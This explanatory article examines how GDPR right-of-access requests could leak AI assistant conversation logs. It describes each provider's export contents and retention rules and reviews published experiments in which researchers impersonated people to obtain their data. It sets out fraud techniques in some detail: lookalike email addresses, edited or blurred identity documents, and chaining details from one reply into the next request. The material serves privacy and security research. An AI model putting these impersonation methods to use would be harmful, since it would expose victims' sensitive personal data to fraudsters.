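# Data access rights as a way for AI conversation logs to leak

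## The right to a copy of one's data

The right of access is the legal right to learn whether an organisation processes one's personal data and to get a copy of that data. It is a fundamental right in the European Union, and Article 15 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets out its content. It applies to banks, shops, employers and hospitals, and also to the companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Those companies store what users type, what the assistant replies and which files users upload. A copy of such a conversation log can be as useful to someone else as to the user who wrote it, and the procedure that delivers the copy to the user can also deliver it to that other person.

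ChatGPT users can export a copy of their account data. According to OpenAI's help page *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, as it stood in July 2026, the user signs in, opens Settings, selects Export under Data controls and confirms. OpenAI can take up to seven days to prepare the files, then sends a download link by email or text message. The link expires after 24 hours, and the user must open it while signed in to the account that made the request. The download is a ZIP file containing the chat history and other account data. In the June 2026 version of the page, OpenAI warned that the download can include sensitive account information and told users to keep the link and the files secure.

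OpenAI also runs a Privacy Portal, a web form for privacy requests. The user selects "Make a Privacy Request", confirms that they have a consumer account, and selects "Download my data". BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT* lists account details, conversation history and uploaded files among the contents of the download. OpenAI sends people who cannot sign in to ChatGPT to this portal. However, in *Data export not visible* on OpenAI's community forum, the user F0rkster described a portal procedure that included logging in, and complained of three cancelled requests in a row.

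### The rules behind the request

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A name, account number or online identifier is enough to identify someone, so a conversation log tied to an account qualifies even if the user never typed their own name. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU regulators that issues guidance on the GDPR, reads the definition broadly. Its *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023) count search activity, activity logs and the contents of communications as personal data. The Board also relies on a court ruling that a candidate's written answers in a professional exam and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data, but the exam questions were not. By analogy, a user's prompts and an assistant's remarks about the user would probably both count.

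The right of access also covers special-category data, which is personal data that gets stricter protection, such as data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation.

The provider has to answer access requests as the "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. OpenAI's purposes, according to its *EU privacy policy*, include answering questions, developing new features, personalising its services and, for users of its Free and Go plans, personalising advertising. The GDPR also covers providers with no office in Europe if they offer goods or services to people in the Union.

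Under Article 15, a person can require a provider to confirm whether it processes their data, give them a copy, and explain the processing, including its purposes, the recipients of the data and the planned storage period. The European Data Protection Board does not consider a summary to be a copy. The copy must include data the provider derived or inferred about the person as well as data the person supplied.

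Access requests are designed to be easy to make. A request needs no particular form, mention of the law or stated reason, and the person may send it to any official contact point of the provider. In the leading case, a German patient wanted his dental records so that he could hold his dentist liable for alleged errors, and the dentist wanted him to pay for the copy. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Protection of personal data* (2023) reports that the judges held he did not have to pay or explain why he wanted it. A provider may charge a reasonable fee for further copies of the same data, but a request made a year later normally counts as a new one and is free.

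A requester's motive can still matter. The same court accepted in 2026 that a provider may refuse even a first request if it can prove abusive intent, according to its press release *A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered abusive* (2026). The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would go further and treat some requests made for purposes other than data protection as abusive. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reported in July that the GDPR changes were still before the Council and the European Parliament.

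Article 12 requires the provider to respond without undue delay and at the latest within one month of receiving the request. The provider may take two further months if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary, but it must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. If the person made the request electronically, the provider must supply the data in a commonly used electronic form unless the person asks for something else.

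Data portability, in Article 20, is easily confused with access but is a narrower right. *The security implications of data subject rights* (Singh and Cobbe, 2019) describes it as a right to receive, in a structured, machine-readable format, the data one has provided, or to transmit that data to another provider without hindrance. It applies only where the processing is automated and based on consent or a contract. In practice, the two rights differ in whether they cover the provider's own inferences. If an assistant's provider has inferred from a user's chats that the user is probably diabetic, it should include that inference in its response to an access request but need not include it in its response to a portability request.

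The United Kingdom has near-identical rules, and Article 15 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) opens with the same right to confirmation and access. California's closest equivalent is the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives OpenAI 45 days to respond to a verified request, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, a summary of the company's terms. Where a person lives often matters less than the statutes suggest, because international companies rarely restrict their download tools or their handling of emailed requests by geography (Bowyer, Holt and colleagues, *Human-GDPR Interaction*, 2022).

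### Access requests and exports

ChatGPT's settings include a self-service export, which produces an archive without staff handling the request. OpenAI offers it to Free, Plus and Pro users and to some education workspaces, but not to Business or Enterprise workspaces or to anyone who is logged out. A provider can limit a product feature in these ways, but it cannot place the same limits on the right of access under Article 15. An access request is a legal demand that the provider has to deal with whether or not it has built an export function.

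A provider may use an export to answer an access request. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a social media service whose users click "Download your personal data" inside their accounts. It regards such tools as an efficient way to comply, but says they must never limit what the person receives. If the export leaves anything out, the provider must supply it by other means. The provider must also handle requests made without the tool.

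Facebook tested that condition in a dispute with Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. The company repeatedly refused to give him all his data, arguing that its download tool already gave users everything "relevant". The Austrian Supreme Court rejected the argument, as René Mahieu recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The Ominous Omnibus* (2025).

Exports and emailed access requests carry different leak risks mainly because of who or what decides to release the data. An export is approved automatically, based largely on control of the account, so an intruder could get one with a stolen password or an unlocked laptop. An emailed request may instead go to an employee who has never met the requester and has a month to reply, and the intruder would need to persuade that employee with a convincing story.

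### What people have learned through the right

The right is far older than AI assistants. It has been part of European data protection law from the beginning, and its official aim is to let people know about the processing of their data and check that it is lawful and accurate. In *Fulfilling data access obligations*, Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024) argue that access reduces an imbalance of power in which platforms know a great deal about their users, who know little about the platforms.

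Mahieu lists cases where the right of access proved useful. The campaign group Privacy International used access requests to expose abuses by data brokers (companies that trade in personal information), and a regulator later imposed a heavy fine. Uber drivers pooled their requests to prove and contest unlawful labour practices. In Slovakia, women who said that hospital staff had sterilised them against their will sought their medical files as evidence. Mahieu also says that investigative journalists depend on the right. He chose these examples to argue against the Commission's proposal, but they are hard to dismiss. In several of them, the requester wanted something other than data protection for its own sake.

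Researchers use the same right in data donation studies, in which participants request their own archives from a platform and pass on parts of them. Software on the participant's device can extract and anonymise the relevant data before the research team receives anything. Hase and colleagues reviewed twelve such projects, run between 2018 and 2024, on subjects including signs of depression on Facebook, information-seeking around political referendums and algorithmic bias on YouTube. They found recurring faults in the archives, such as missing information and undocumented format changes. None of the twelve projects collected logs from an AI assistant.

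People who request their data out of curiosity tend to get less. Bowyer and colleagues followed ten people through 41 requests to 28 organisations, including Apple, Facebook, Google, Spotify and a football club. Many responses were incomplete or hard to understand, and participants mostly trusted the organisations less afterwards, although the more transparent ones earned some trust. The ten volunteers were recruited through connections at one English university, so they are not a representative sample of the public. Still, the study suggests that the famous cases are not typical, and that the right does most for people who know what they are looking for and are prepared to fight for it.

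Users of AI assistants have the same interest in checking what a company keeps about them, and perhaps a stronger one, given what they tell the assistant. Preventing leaks by making access harder for everyone would therefore seriously harm that interest.

### Where a request can go wrong

An archive usually reveals more than the account it came from. Singh and Cobbe point out that a social media archive can expose "deleted" messages and blocked contacts that ordinary use of the account would not show. The archive also gathers years of activity into one file that anyone can copy.

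The provider must by law hand this file over and keep it safe. Answering a request is itself processing, so the GDPR's security duties apply to it, and giving data to someone with no right to them can amount to a personal data breach. A provider that fails to honour the right can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so it can't avoid risk by refusing every request. Singh and Cobbe give half those figures as the maximum for security failures, but confidentiality is also one of the GDPR's basic principles, and breaches of those carry the higher maximum.

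The procedure can fail at four points. The first is the request itself, which may come from an impostor. Because requesters don't have to fill in a form, pay a fee or explain themselves, the remaining obstacle for an impostor is the identity check, which Article 12 lets a provider tighten when it has reasonable doubts. The impostor may be a stranger using a false name or someone who already has access to the victim's account. For the second case, Singh and Cobbe suggest sending a confirmation link to the registered email address, which works as long as the intruder does not also control the mailbox.

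The provider can also compile the wrong data. It has to search all its systems by identifiers such as a name, customer number, username or IP address. Some organisations still do this manually, and the European Data Protection Board describes an administrator who emails each department, collects the replies and forwards them. A mismatched identifier or misplaced file can then put one person's records into another's archive. Singh and Cobbe cite a reported case in which the response to one requester included another requester's data. Such mistakes have exposed recordings from Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. In these misdeliveries, the provider releases the data through its own error and the recipient deceives nobody.

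Even a correct archive for a genuine requester can go to the wrong place, such as an old address or an inbox that someone else reads. OpenAI reduces this risk by using a link that expires after 24 hours and requiring the user to sign in to the same account. Neither measure protects a ZIP file once it is on a shared computer. Singh and Cobbe propose encrypting the archive with a password the user chooses, which would give stray copies some protection, but they describe such measures as uncommon.

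The last failure is that an archive can contain other people's data even when the company identifies the requester, compiles the archive and delivers it correctly. Message histories are the standard example, because the European Data Protection Board says the right of access may cover messages the requester received as well as those they sent, subject to Article 15's protection of the rights and freedoms of others. Household accounts can also mix people's data, and participants in the study by Bowyer and colleagues gave this as one reason for dropping companies such as Netflix and the supermarket chain Morrisons from their lists. A conversation log can mix people's data within a single paragraph, when a user pastes in a friend's message or describes a partner's illness and asks the assistant what to do.

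## What a request for AI conversation logs brings back

An archive from an AI assistant normally contains the full text of the user's conversations, and often the files, voice recordings and feedback that went with them. Providers differ in what else they include, so the damage from a wrongly released archive depends partly on which assistant the person used.

### What each provider returns

ChatGPT's archive is one of the fullest. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) lists the files in archives collected from 300 users. One file holds profile details such as the user's name, email address and phone number. Another holds the conversations, including prompts, replies and metadata such as the time of each message and the model used. Other files list the chats the user shared and the replies the user rated. The archive also includes PDFs and images that the user uploaded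 or ChatGPT generated.

OpenAI's ZIP file now includes a viewer that opens in an ordinary browser and lets the user search the conversations and preview files. The viewer helps people check their own data, because the raw conversations come in JSON, a format meant for software. It would be just as useful to a thief searching someone else's archive for a diagnosis or an employer's name.

Voice recordings can take up more space than text. The Local Stack's *I Asked an AI Chatbot for My Data* describes a blogger's 482-megabyte ChatGPT archive, which held 334 megabytes of recordings of the blogger's own voice, along with 971 conversations and 71 images. This is one paying customer's account, written with an AI's help, so it only illustrates how large an archive can get.

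Claude's archive leaves out more. According to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*, the archive includes conversations, account data, any voice recordings the user has shared with the company and, with some exceptions, saved monthly recaps. It omits the original files the user uploaded and the dashboard from Claude's Personal Finance feature. Portable AI Memory's *Anthropic / Claude*, a technical guide to the format, lists separate files for conversations, memories, projects and users in an archive from February 2026. Omitting uploads only partly limits a leak. If someone uploads a hospital letter and asks what it means, the archive still includes Claude's explanation of it.

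Google delivers Gemini data through Takeout, its download service for all Google products. According to Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data*, chats, uploads and generated media are under "My Activity", while the box marked "Gemini" covers only Gems, which are customised versions of the assistant. A user who ticks only "Gemini" will therefore get an archive without any chats. The archive may also omit changes made between the request and the archive's creation.

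If the user leaves the Keep Activity setting on, the activity record stores, besides chat text, audio, video and shared screens from live sessions, feedback, location and information from websites visited with Gemini, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Google reduces the location to a general area of more than three square kilometres before storing it. When Gemini reads pages in Chrome, Google logs their content to the account temporarily but does not store it in the activity record.

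Some archives contain text that the user never saw. Gemini writes three draft replies to each prompt and shows one by default. Google's *Export Gemini data*, which covers the export tool for organisations, warns that the download includes all three.

Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* says the company stores a recording and a transcript of what a user asks Alexa, along with any typed requests. Users can review these in the Alexa app. They can also request a copy through Amazon's general data request form, which requires them to sign in and choose the categories of data they want, according to the company's *Request your personal information*. Amazon may also hold other records, including attachments, notes, product searches and the actions Alexa took. Companies that make add-on "skills" for Alexa keep their own data, so a user might have to ask them separately.

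### What 300 archives contained

Karnam and colleagues built a dataset called InVivoGPT from their 300 donated archives. It contains 825,672 turns in 138,231 conversations, where a turn is one prompt and the reply to it. The researchers recruited donors through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only ChatGPT users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Donors followed instructions for obtaining their data under the right of access, then uploaded it to the team's website between July 2025 and January 2026. The team paid donors $5 for their conversations and smaller sums for other, optional files. It did not collect the file with profile details.

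Karnam and colleagues describe every donation as an exercise of GDPR rights, but 149 of the 300 donors lived in the United States, where users can download their data from OpenAI but the GDPR doesn't normally apply. The rest lived in Germany, Italy, Spain and France.

The average donor had 461 conversations and had been active for 714 days. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1 per cent of conversations, followed by finance at 9.4 per cent. Mental health accounted for another 5.7 per cent. At those rates, an average archive would contain about 73 conversations on health or mental health.

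The researchers read the opening prompts of 50 conversations on each topic. Health questions ranged from weight loss and skin care to medication doses, symptoms and possible diagnoses. In the mental-health conversations, people sought emotional support, relationship advice and ways to cope with anxiety or depression. Health made up a 33 per cent larger share of conversations with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, and mental health a 19 per cent larger share. Because GPT-4o largely replaced GPT-3.5 as the default, these differences may reflect the change of model, people growing used to ChatGPT, or both.

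A conversation about health does not necessarily reveal anything about the user, who may be asking out of curiosity or for a school essay. Karnam and colleagues therefore also looked for personal data in what people typed. They found some in 35 per cent of all conversations, about half of those on health, and more than half of those on mental health. Early in the period, 60 to 70 per cent of participants disclosed personal data, and by the end more than 90 per cent did.

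These figures have two limitations. GPT-4o did the labelling, and when the researchers checked a sample of 50 conversations by hand, it was right about the topic 70 per cent of the time and about personal data 79 per cent of the time. The entry requirements also excluded occasional users, so the average archive in InVivoGPT is bigger than a typical one. This exclusion matters less for judging leaks, because heavy users have the most to lose.

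Other teams have since collected archives on a larger scale. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who exported them with ChatGPT's self-service tool. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses the same collection and describes how the researchers removed the profile data, then used software to replace names, places and phone numbers in the messages with neutral labels. They needed the second step because people also identify themselves in what they write. Someone who obtained an archive by fraud would get the uncleaned version. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), a study of assistant memory, analysed data from 80 InVivoGPT donors.

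### Which records the law reaches

Two 2023 rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union help settle what a provider must supply under Article 15, regardless of what it chooses to include in its export.

The first, case C-487/21, began when a man asked CRIF, an Austrian credit information agency, for his data. CRIF sent a summary list, but he wanted copies of the emails and database extracts in which the data appeared. The court held that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the personal data. The person isn't entitled to every document that mentions them, but the provider must supply extracts, or even whole documents, if the person needs them to use their GDPR rights effectively. In doing so, the provider must take other people's rights into account.

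For a conversation log, the ruling favours releasing prompts and replies together, word for word. A prompt such as "yes, but what if I've already told her?" is personal data, but it means very little without the exchange around it. This reading of the law serves the user best, but it also produces the most revealing archive.

Case C-579/21 dealt with records of who had looked at a person's data. An employee of a Finnish bank, who was also its customer, learned that other staff had consulted his customer data in 2013. He later asked the bank who had done so, when and why. The court held that he could learn the dates and purposes. He could not normally learn the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights effectively, and even then the employees' own rights had to be weighed. Neither case involved an AI assistant, but by analogy,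 a user could probably ask an AI company when and why its staff had opened a conversation. The standard exports described above do not list this information.

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a provider that can show it can no longer tell whose data it has does not have to answer an access request for that data, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Google separates some chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. An archive produced for an access request would probably omit those copies, which protects them well from an impostor but also keeps them from the user.

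### Training data and the complaint against OpenAI

A user's words may also be in the training data a company uses to build its models. OpenAI lets consumer users choose in their settings whether it may use their chats to improve its models. Training data also include text from the public internet, which can mention people who have never opened an account. OpenAI treats training data and account data differently when someone asks for a copy, as a Dutch user's complaint shows.

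The user sent OpenAI an access request on 17 June 2023. The user asked for the categories of personal data the company had processed, a copy of all personal data used to train any model, and the legal ground for using it. The user also asked which third parties had supplied or received the user's data, and whether OpenAI considered any of its processing to fall under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The user was not satisfied with the reply and complained to the Dutch data protection authority on 4 October. In April 2024, the Dutch authority passed the case to the Irish Data Protection Commission because the complaint concerned OpenAI's Irish company. The Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes what followed.

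The Irish regulator wrote to OpenAI on 25 September 2024. OpenAI responded to the user three weeks later, sixteen months after the original request. It sent a copy of the personal data it held, the categories of data, details of who had received the data, and information about its retention policy and model training. The user replied the next day that OpenAI still did not make personal data easy to access, and raised the right to object to the use of their data for training.

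OpenAI answered on 4 November. It said that its training data are unstructured, do not link information to particular identities, and have no index like a search engine's that would let the company find everything about a given person. It could search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but that would not find every passage about the user. It had searched for the user's verified email address and found nothing. OpenAI also promised to filter the user's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from the account.

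The dispute appeared resolved to the regulator, which asked the user to object by a set date if they disagreed. It heard nothing more, treated the complaint as withdrawn and signed its record on 9 May 2025. It therefore never decided whether searching for an email address satisfies Article 15, and the record describes no independent test of OpenAI's explanation.

That explanation is plausible, but a lawsuit has since raised doubts about what OpenAI can search. In July 2026, *The New York Times* and other news organisations asked a federal judge to penalise the company, accusing it of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request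 for comment. Finding copies of known articles is much easier than finding every mention of a private individual, who may share a name with thousands of others. But the accusation, if true, would suggest that regulators should ask more about the tools before accepting that OpenAI can search only by identifier.

An access request mostly exposes the log attached to an account. An impostor who successfully posed as the account holder could get years of conversations. An impostor who asked what ChatGPT's training data contained about someone would get little more than the result of an email search, according to OpenAI's description of its systems.

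### How retention sets the size of a leak

A provider can only release data it still has, so its deletion rules limit what a single request can expose. By default, ChatGPT has almost no such limit. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, saved chats, including archived ones, stay in the account until the user deletes them or a workspace's own policy removes them. When the user deletes a chat, it disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has already separated the chat from the account or must keep the data for security or legal reasons.

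Gemini deletes activity after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. The average InVivoGPT donor had been active on ChatGPT for 714 days, so an 18-month limit would have removed roughly the oldest five months of that history. Alexa users can choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months. They can also tell Amazon not to save voice recordings, but it still keeps transcripts and typed requests for 30 days after the last interaction in a chat.

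Temporary chats leave less data behind, but they are not deleted immediately. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats with the user's account for 72 hours. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company may keep a copy of a temporary conversation for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

Deletion also takes time. Amazon warns that it may supply data in response to an access request while it is still processing the deletion, so a recording that the user thinks is gone could appear in an archive. OpenAI says that its export cannot restore deleted chats. However, during the 30 days that a deleted chat remains on OpenAI's systems, it is arguably still personal data that the company holds, which would make it subject to an access request.

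A court can override all of these periods. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* recounts. The order came in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it affected users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business customers who built on its models, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. For almost five months, when consumers deleted a chat, it disappeared from their view but OpenAI kept a separate copy.

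OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts associated with web domains that the news organisations had identified, wherever the users were. The order set no end date for either duty. In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the remaining data, from April to September of that year, and that the company could use the data only to meet legal obligations.

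Because of that restriction, an ordinary export is unlikely to include the preserved chats. It is less clear whether a formal access request could reach them, since answering one is itself a legal obligation. The exemption for European and British logs has made the question less pressing, because it removed most of the data the GDPR would apply to from the store.

Some stored conversations left OpenAI through the lawsuit. On 5 January 2026, the court upheld orders requiring the company to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI had fought the demand as an invasion of privacy, but it confirms in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied. It used a process intended to remove or mask private information in the logs, and it restricted what the newspapers could copy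 or print. An archive released in response to an access request has neither protection and includes the user's name.

The news organisations' July 2026 motion accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding its search tools. The company thus faces pressure from users to delete conversations sooner and from opponents in court to keep them longer. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that on 2 November 2026 the case was still awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial.

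## Experiments with requests made in another person's name

Between 2018 and April 2021, several research teams tested whether organisations would hand a person's data to someone who only claimed to be that person, and many organisations did. The teams sent impersonated requests (access requests in another person's name) to banks, shops, hotels, railways, schools and websites. They used the names of volunteers, who were often the researchers themselves.

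These tests all took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and no experiment published since then reports sending an impersonated request to a company that runs an AI assistant. The tests can show how organisations in general treat a stranger with a plausible story, but any conclusion about conversation logs is an inference.

### What a stranger could get by email

The best-known test is Pavur and Knerr's *GDPArrrrr* (2019). Casey Knerr, a security consultant, agreed to be the victim but took no part in the requests made in her name. The simulated attacker knew her full name and some email addresses and phone numbers that a stranger could find or guess. The attacker used a new email account in her name to send the same general request to 150 organisations, in two waves of 75.

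The researchers forged nothing, but when an organisation asked for weak proof, such as a postmarked envelope, they sent a genuine one to see what a forgery would have achieved. They did not try to fake a passport, a phone interview or a sworn statement if an organisation asked for one.

Slightly more than half of the organisations, roughly 80, held data about Knerr. About a quarter of those, or about 20, released sensitive data without checking who was asking. Another 15 per cent asked for proof that the researchers thought easy to steal or forge, such as a signed statement. About 40 per cent asked for proof that this attacker could not supply, most often a login or an email from the registered address. Some 5 per cent wrongly said they had no data on her, and 3 per cent misread the request and deleted her account.

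Some organizations asked for strong proof of identity but then accepted less. A gaming company with revenue above $1 billion asked the requester to log in, but sent the data after the requester claimed to have forgotten the password. A British rail operator first demanded a copy of a passport, then accepted a postmarked envelope instead.

The replies contained more than 60 items of personal information, counting each new type of data from each organisation as one item. The researchers rated about 15 per cent of them as highly sensitive. An education company sent Knerr's full US Social Security number without any check. A threat intelligence firm she had never heard of sent usernames and passwords from old data breaches, and some of those passwords still worked on at least ten of her accounts, including one at an online bank. Most of the other items, such as phone numbers, purchases and several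 years of rail journeys, were less dangerous on their own.

Even a refusal could reveal whether someone had used a service. About two thirds of the organisations that replied, including online dating sites, revealed whether Knerr had used theirs. If the maker of a companion chatbot replied similarly, an impostor would learn that the victim used one.

A team at Hasselt University in Belgium had already run a smaller test with a better-informed attacker. In *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"* (2019), Di Martino, Robyns and colleagues describe impersonating two consenting co-authors between October 2018 and March 2019. The attacker started with each victim's name, email address, home address and one public social media profile. The victims also listed organisations that they knew held their data, so the team did not send requests to companies that had no data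 on them.

Of the 55 organisations on the list, 14 accepted requests only through a web page behind a login, and none of them released anything to the attacker. The other 41 had staff handle requests by hand. Of those, 15 released personal data to the attacker, 22 did not and 4 never answered. The leaked data included financial transactions, places visited, with GPS coordinates, and browsing history from news sites. Four of the five financial institutions failed the test, compared with two of the twelve entertainment companies, but groups this small are weak evidence about whole industries.

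Unlike Pavur and Knerr, the Belgian team altered documents. With approval from the university's ethics committee, it edited a scan of an identity card to look like the victim's. Eight of the 15 organisations failed the test only because of the edited copy. The other seven gave way to persuasion or accepted details that anyone could look up.

One financial institution refused to email the data to the attacker and sent it to the victim's real home address instead. It then accepted an instruction emailed from the attacker's address to delete the victim's phone number and change the recorded level of education. An impostor who can edit a record this way may be able to weaken the next identity check without seeing the data.

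### Requests by post

In 2018, Cagnazzo, Holz and Pohlmann ran a small case study on their own data for *GDPiRated* (2019), sending requests to municipal bodies, healthcare organisations and other providers of sensitive services. According to a later summary by Bufalieri, La Morgia and colleagues in *GDPR* (2020), the attacker first got companies to update the victim's details, then asked for the data some days later, and 10 of 14 German companies released it.

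Cagnazzo and colleagues found that organisations checked identity less well for requests sent by letter than for those made online. Lack of practice may be one reason. A company with more than nine million customers later told the Hasselt researchers that it received only one or two postal requests a year.

The Hasselt team itself used post when it went back to the organisations from its 2019 experiment. It had since told each vulnerable organisation what went wrong and how to fix it. *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR 'Right Of Access' Policies* (Di Martino, Meers and colleagues, 2022) describes the second attempt, which began in December 2020. The team left out the 14 organisations with automatic systems and one that had gone bankrupt, which left 40.

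This time the team impersonated five university employees, with their consent. It sent the requests by registered letter, with an edited copy of an identity card and an explanation of why the reply should go to a new email address. Each employee controlled the mailbox at that address and blacked out personal data in the replies before the researchers saw them. The results were no better than before.

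| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted by hand | 41 | 40 |
| Released data to the attacker | 15 | 17 |
| Did not release data to the attacker | 22 | 17 |
| Did not respond | 4 | 3 |
| No clear result | none | 3 |

The paper's two headline percentages come from comparing the columns organisation by organisation. Eight of the original 15 organisations released data in both years, and these are the 53 per cent that had "not corrected" their policies. Di Martino and colleagues credit four of the other seven with better policies. Of the remaining three, one never collected its letter and another deleted the victim's data.

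Nine organisations released data in 2021 but not in 2019. Three of them had not answered in 2019, so nobody knows whether they would have released data then. The other six had passed the test in 2019, and they are the 27 per cent (six out of 22) that had "potentially weakened" their policies.

The word "potentially" matters because the attack had also changed. In 2019, five organisations had protected the data by relying on the victim's registered email address. In 2021, all five accepted the letter's explanation and used the new address. They may have had the same rule in both years but been given a more convincing explanation in 2021. The team also notes that staff were working from home during the pandemic, which may have made the attack easier.

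The 53 per cent figure is stronger evidence because the researchers had already told those organisations about the problem, and insisting on the registered address would have defeated both attacks. Nine of the organisations warned in 2019 had promised to take the advice into account, but six of those nine released data again. One organisation told the researchers that the letter was its first access request, although the same team had sent it one two years earlier.

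### Lookalike addresses and unreadable identity cards

Bufalieri and colleagues sent ordinary, truthful requests for their own data to 326 organisations, and 212 supplied it. Later papers often describe this study as the largest of these experiments, with 326 or 334 organisations, but neither figure is the number of organisations that the researchers tried to deceive. The 334 were popular websites that they selected at the start. They added 12 other organisations, such as banks and advertising trackers, and dropped 5 sites that would not let them register, which left 341. They had no way to make a request to 9 of these, and 6 more took requests only by post or by international phone call, which left the 326.

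The impersonation test covered 51 organisations that had earlier accepted a request from the email address on the account without asking for further proof. The researchers wrote to them again from an address that closely resembled the real one, knowing only the account holder's name and email address. Nineteen sent the data. At least ten of those had noticed that the addresses did not match. They first replied that they held nothing under the new address, then sent the data when the requester pointed to the old one. One organisation changed the account's login details to the impersonator's address.

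Most of the others asked for further proof, such as an identity document or a message from the original address. One adult site responded by deleting the victim's account, which kept the data from the attacker but gave the victim no warning.

Bufalieri and colleagues also tested whether organisations examine the identity documents they demand. They used a genuine document belonging to one of the researchers, not a forgery, but blurred the image and covered everything except the name and date of birth. Of 25 organisations, 21 accepted this version, and the other four accepted a copy that was blurred but not covered. If staff accept a document they can barely read, asking for one does little to verify identity and mainly leaves the organisation with another sensitive file in its mailbox.

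### How one reply helps the next request

Identity checks often rely on facts about a person, and an access request can reveal those facts. An attacker can therefore use details from one reply, such as a home address, as proof in the next request. Pavur and Knerr did this by adding what they had learned in the first wave of letters to the second. By the end, replies from several organisations had given them ten digits of Knerr's payment card number, the card's expiry date and issuing bank, and the postcode.

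*From Shield to Sword* (Gladis, Salge and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and fullest study of such chained requests. It covers 718 requests that six attackers sent in the names of three volunteers. The attackers, who worked between November 2020 and February 2021, had no experience of this kind of deception. They had never met the volunteers and started with only the volunteers' names and workplaces. They spent a week searching public sources, then sent requests in three rounds of about 33 days each. The rules barred them from forging documents, making phone calls in a volunteer's name or intercepting post.

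The consent arrangements were unusually careful. Each victim created the false email account and sent the attackers' drafts unchanged. Legally, every request therefore came from the person it concerned, and no organisation released data to an outsider. The victims could also withhold any reply from the attackers, and did so once.

The three victims differed in how much they had made public about themselves. The first, a professor, had a detailed public CV, and the attackers found a date of birth and a probable home address before sending any requests. They used details from the CV in a request to the professor's old school, which returned scanned records with the parents' names and address, the family's religion and the name of the primary school. The second victim was a more typical internet user. Only a hotel chain released data in the first round, but it supplied a home address and a full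 booking history. The second round led to six larger leaks.

The third victim knew a lot about computer security, used pseudonyms and had asked companies to delete old accounts. The first round of 99 requests produced no personal data. Then a local energy company sent the victim's home address, private email address, bank account number and electricity bills, although the name was the only detail in the request that matched its records. In the third round, a games retailer added the date of birth. The victim's caution had slowed the attackers, who needed three rounds to learn slightly more about this person than public sources had told them about the professor before the first round. By the end, the attackers had the home address, date of birth, private email address and bank account number of all three people.

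An attacker can use data from one organisation to obtain more from the next, even when every organisation behaves reasonably. Gladis and colleagues give the example of a company that holds a customer's name, date of birth, place of birth and bank account number. It asks for three of these as proof of identity and then, as the law requires, sends a copy of everything, which gives the attacker the fourth to use at the next company. Organisations must also reply when they hold no data. If all but one of a country's airlines say they have no data on someone, the attacker knows which airline that person flies with.

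Di Martino and colleagues doubt that chaining would work on a large scale, because many organisations send their reply to the victim's real address as well as the attacker's. A victim who received a few of these replies could warn other companies. Gladis and colleagues found that sending hundreds of emails was easy to automate, but the replies varied so much that a person had to read them and decide what to do next. They expected AI to remove some of that work, and found that ChatGPT could already write a request as persuasive as their attackers' own. Current language models can routinely sort untidy correspondence, so the need for a person to handle replies has probably fallen a good deal since 2021.

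A conversation log could be valuable at either end of such a chain, though nobody has tested either route. People mention their employers, doctors, insurers and addresses to an assistant, and an attacker could use these details to support requests elsewhere. An attacker who gained control of the victim's mailbox or phone number at the end of the chain could also open the victim's assistant account.

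### Why staff gave way

Someone trying to trick an employee into revealing data normally has to invent a reason for asking and some pressure to answer. Pavur and Knerr point out that the GDPR supplies both. The requester needs no reason beyond the right itself, and the organisation faces a deadline and a possible fine. A nervous employee may therefore see refusing a genuine customer as a bigger risk than answering an impostor.

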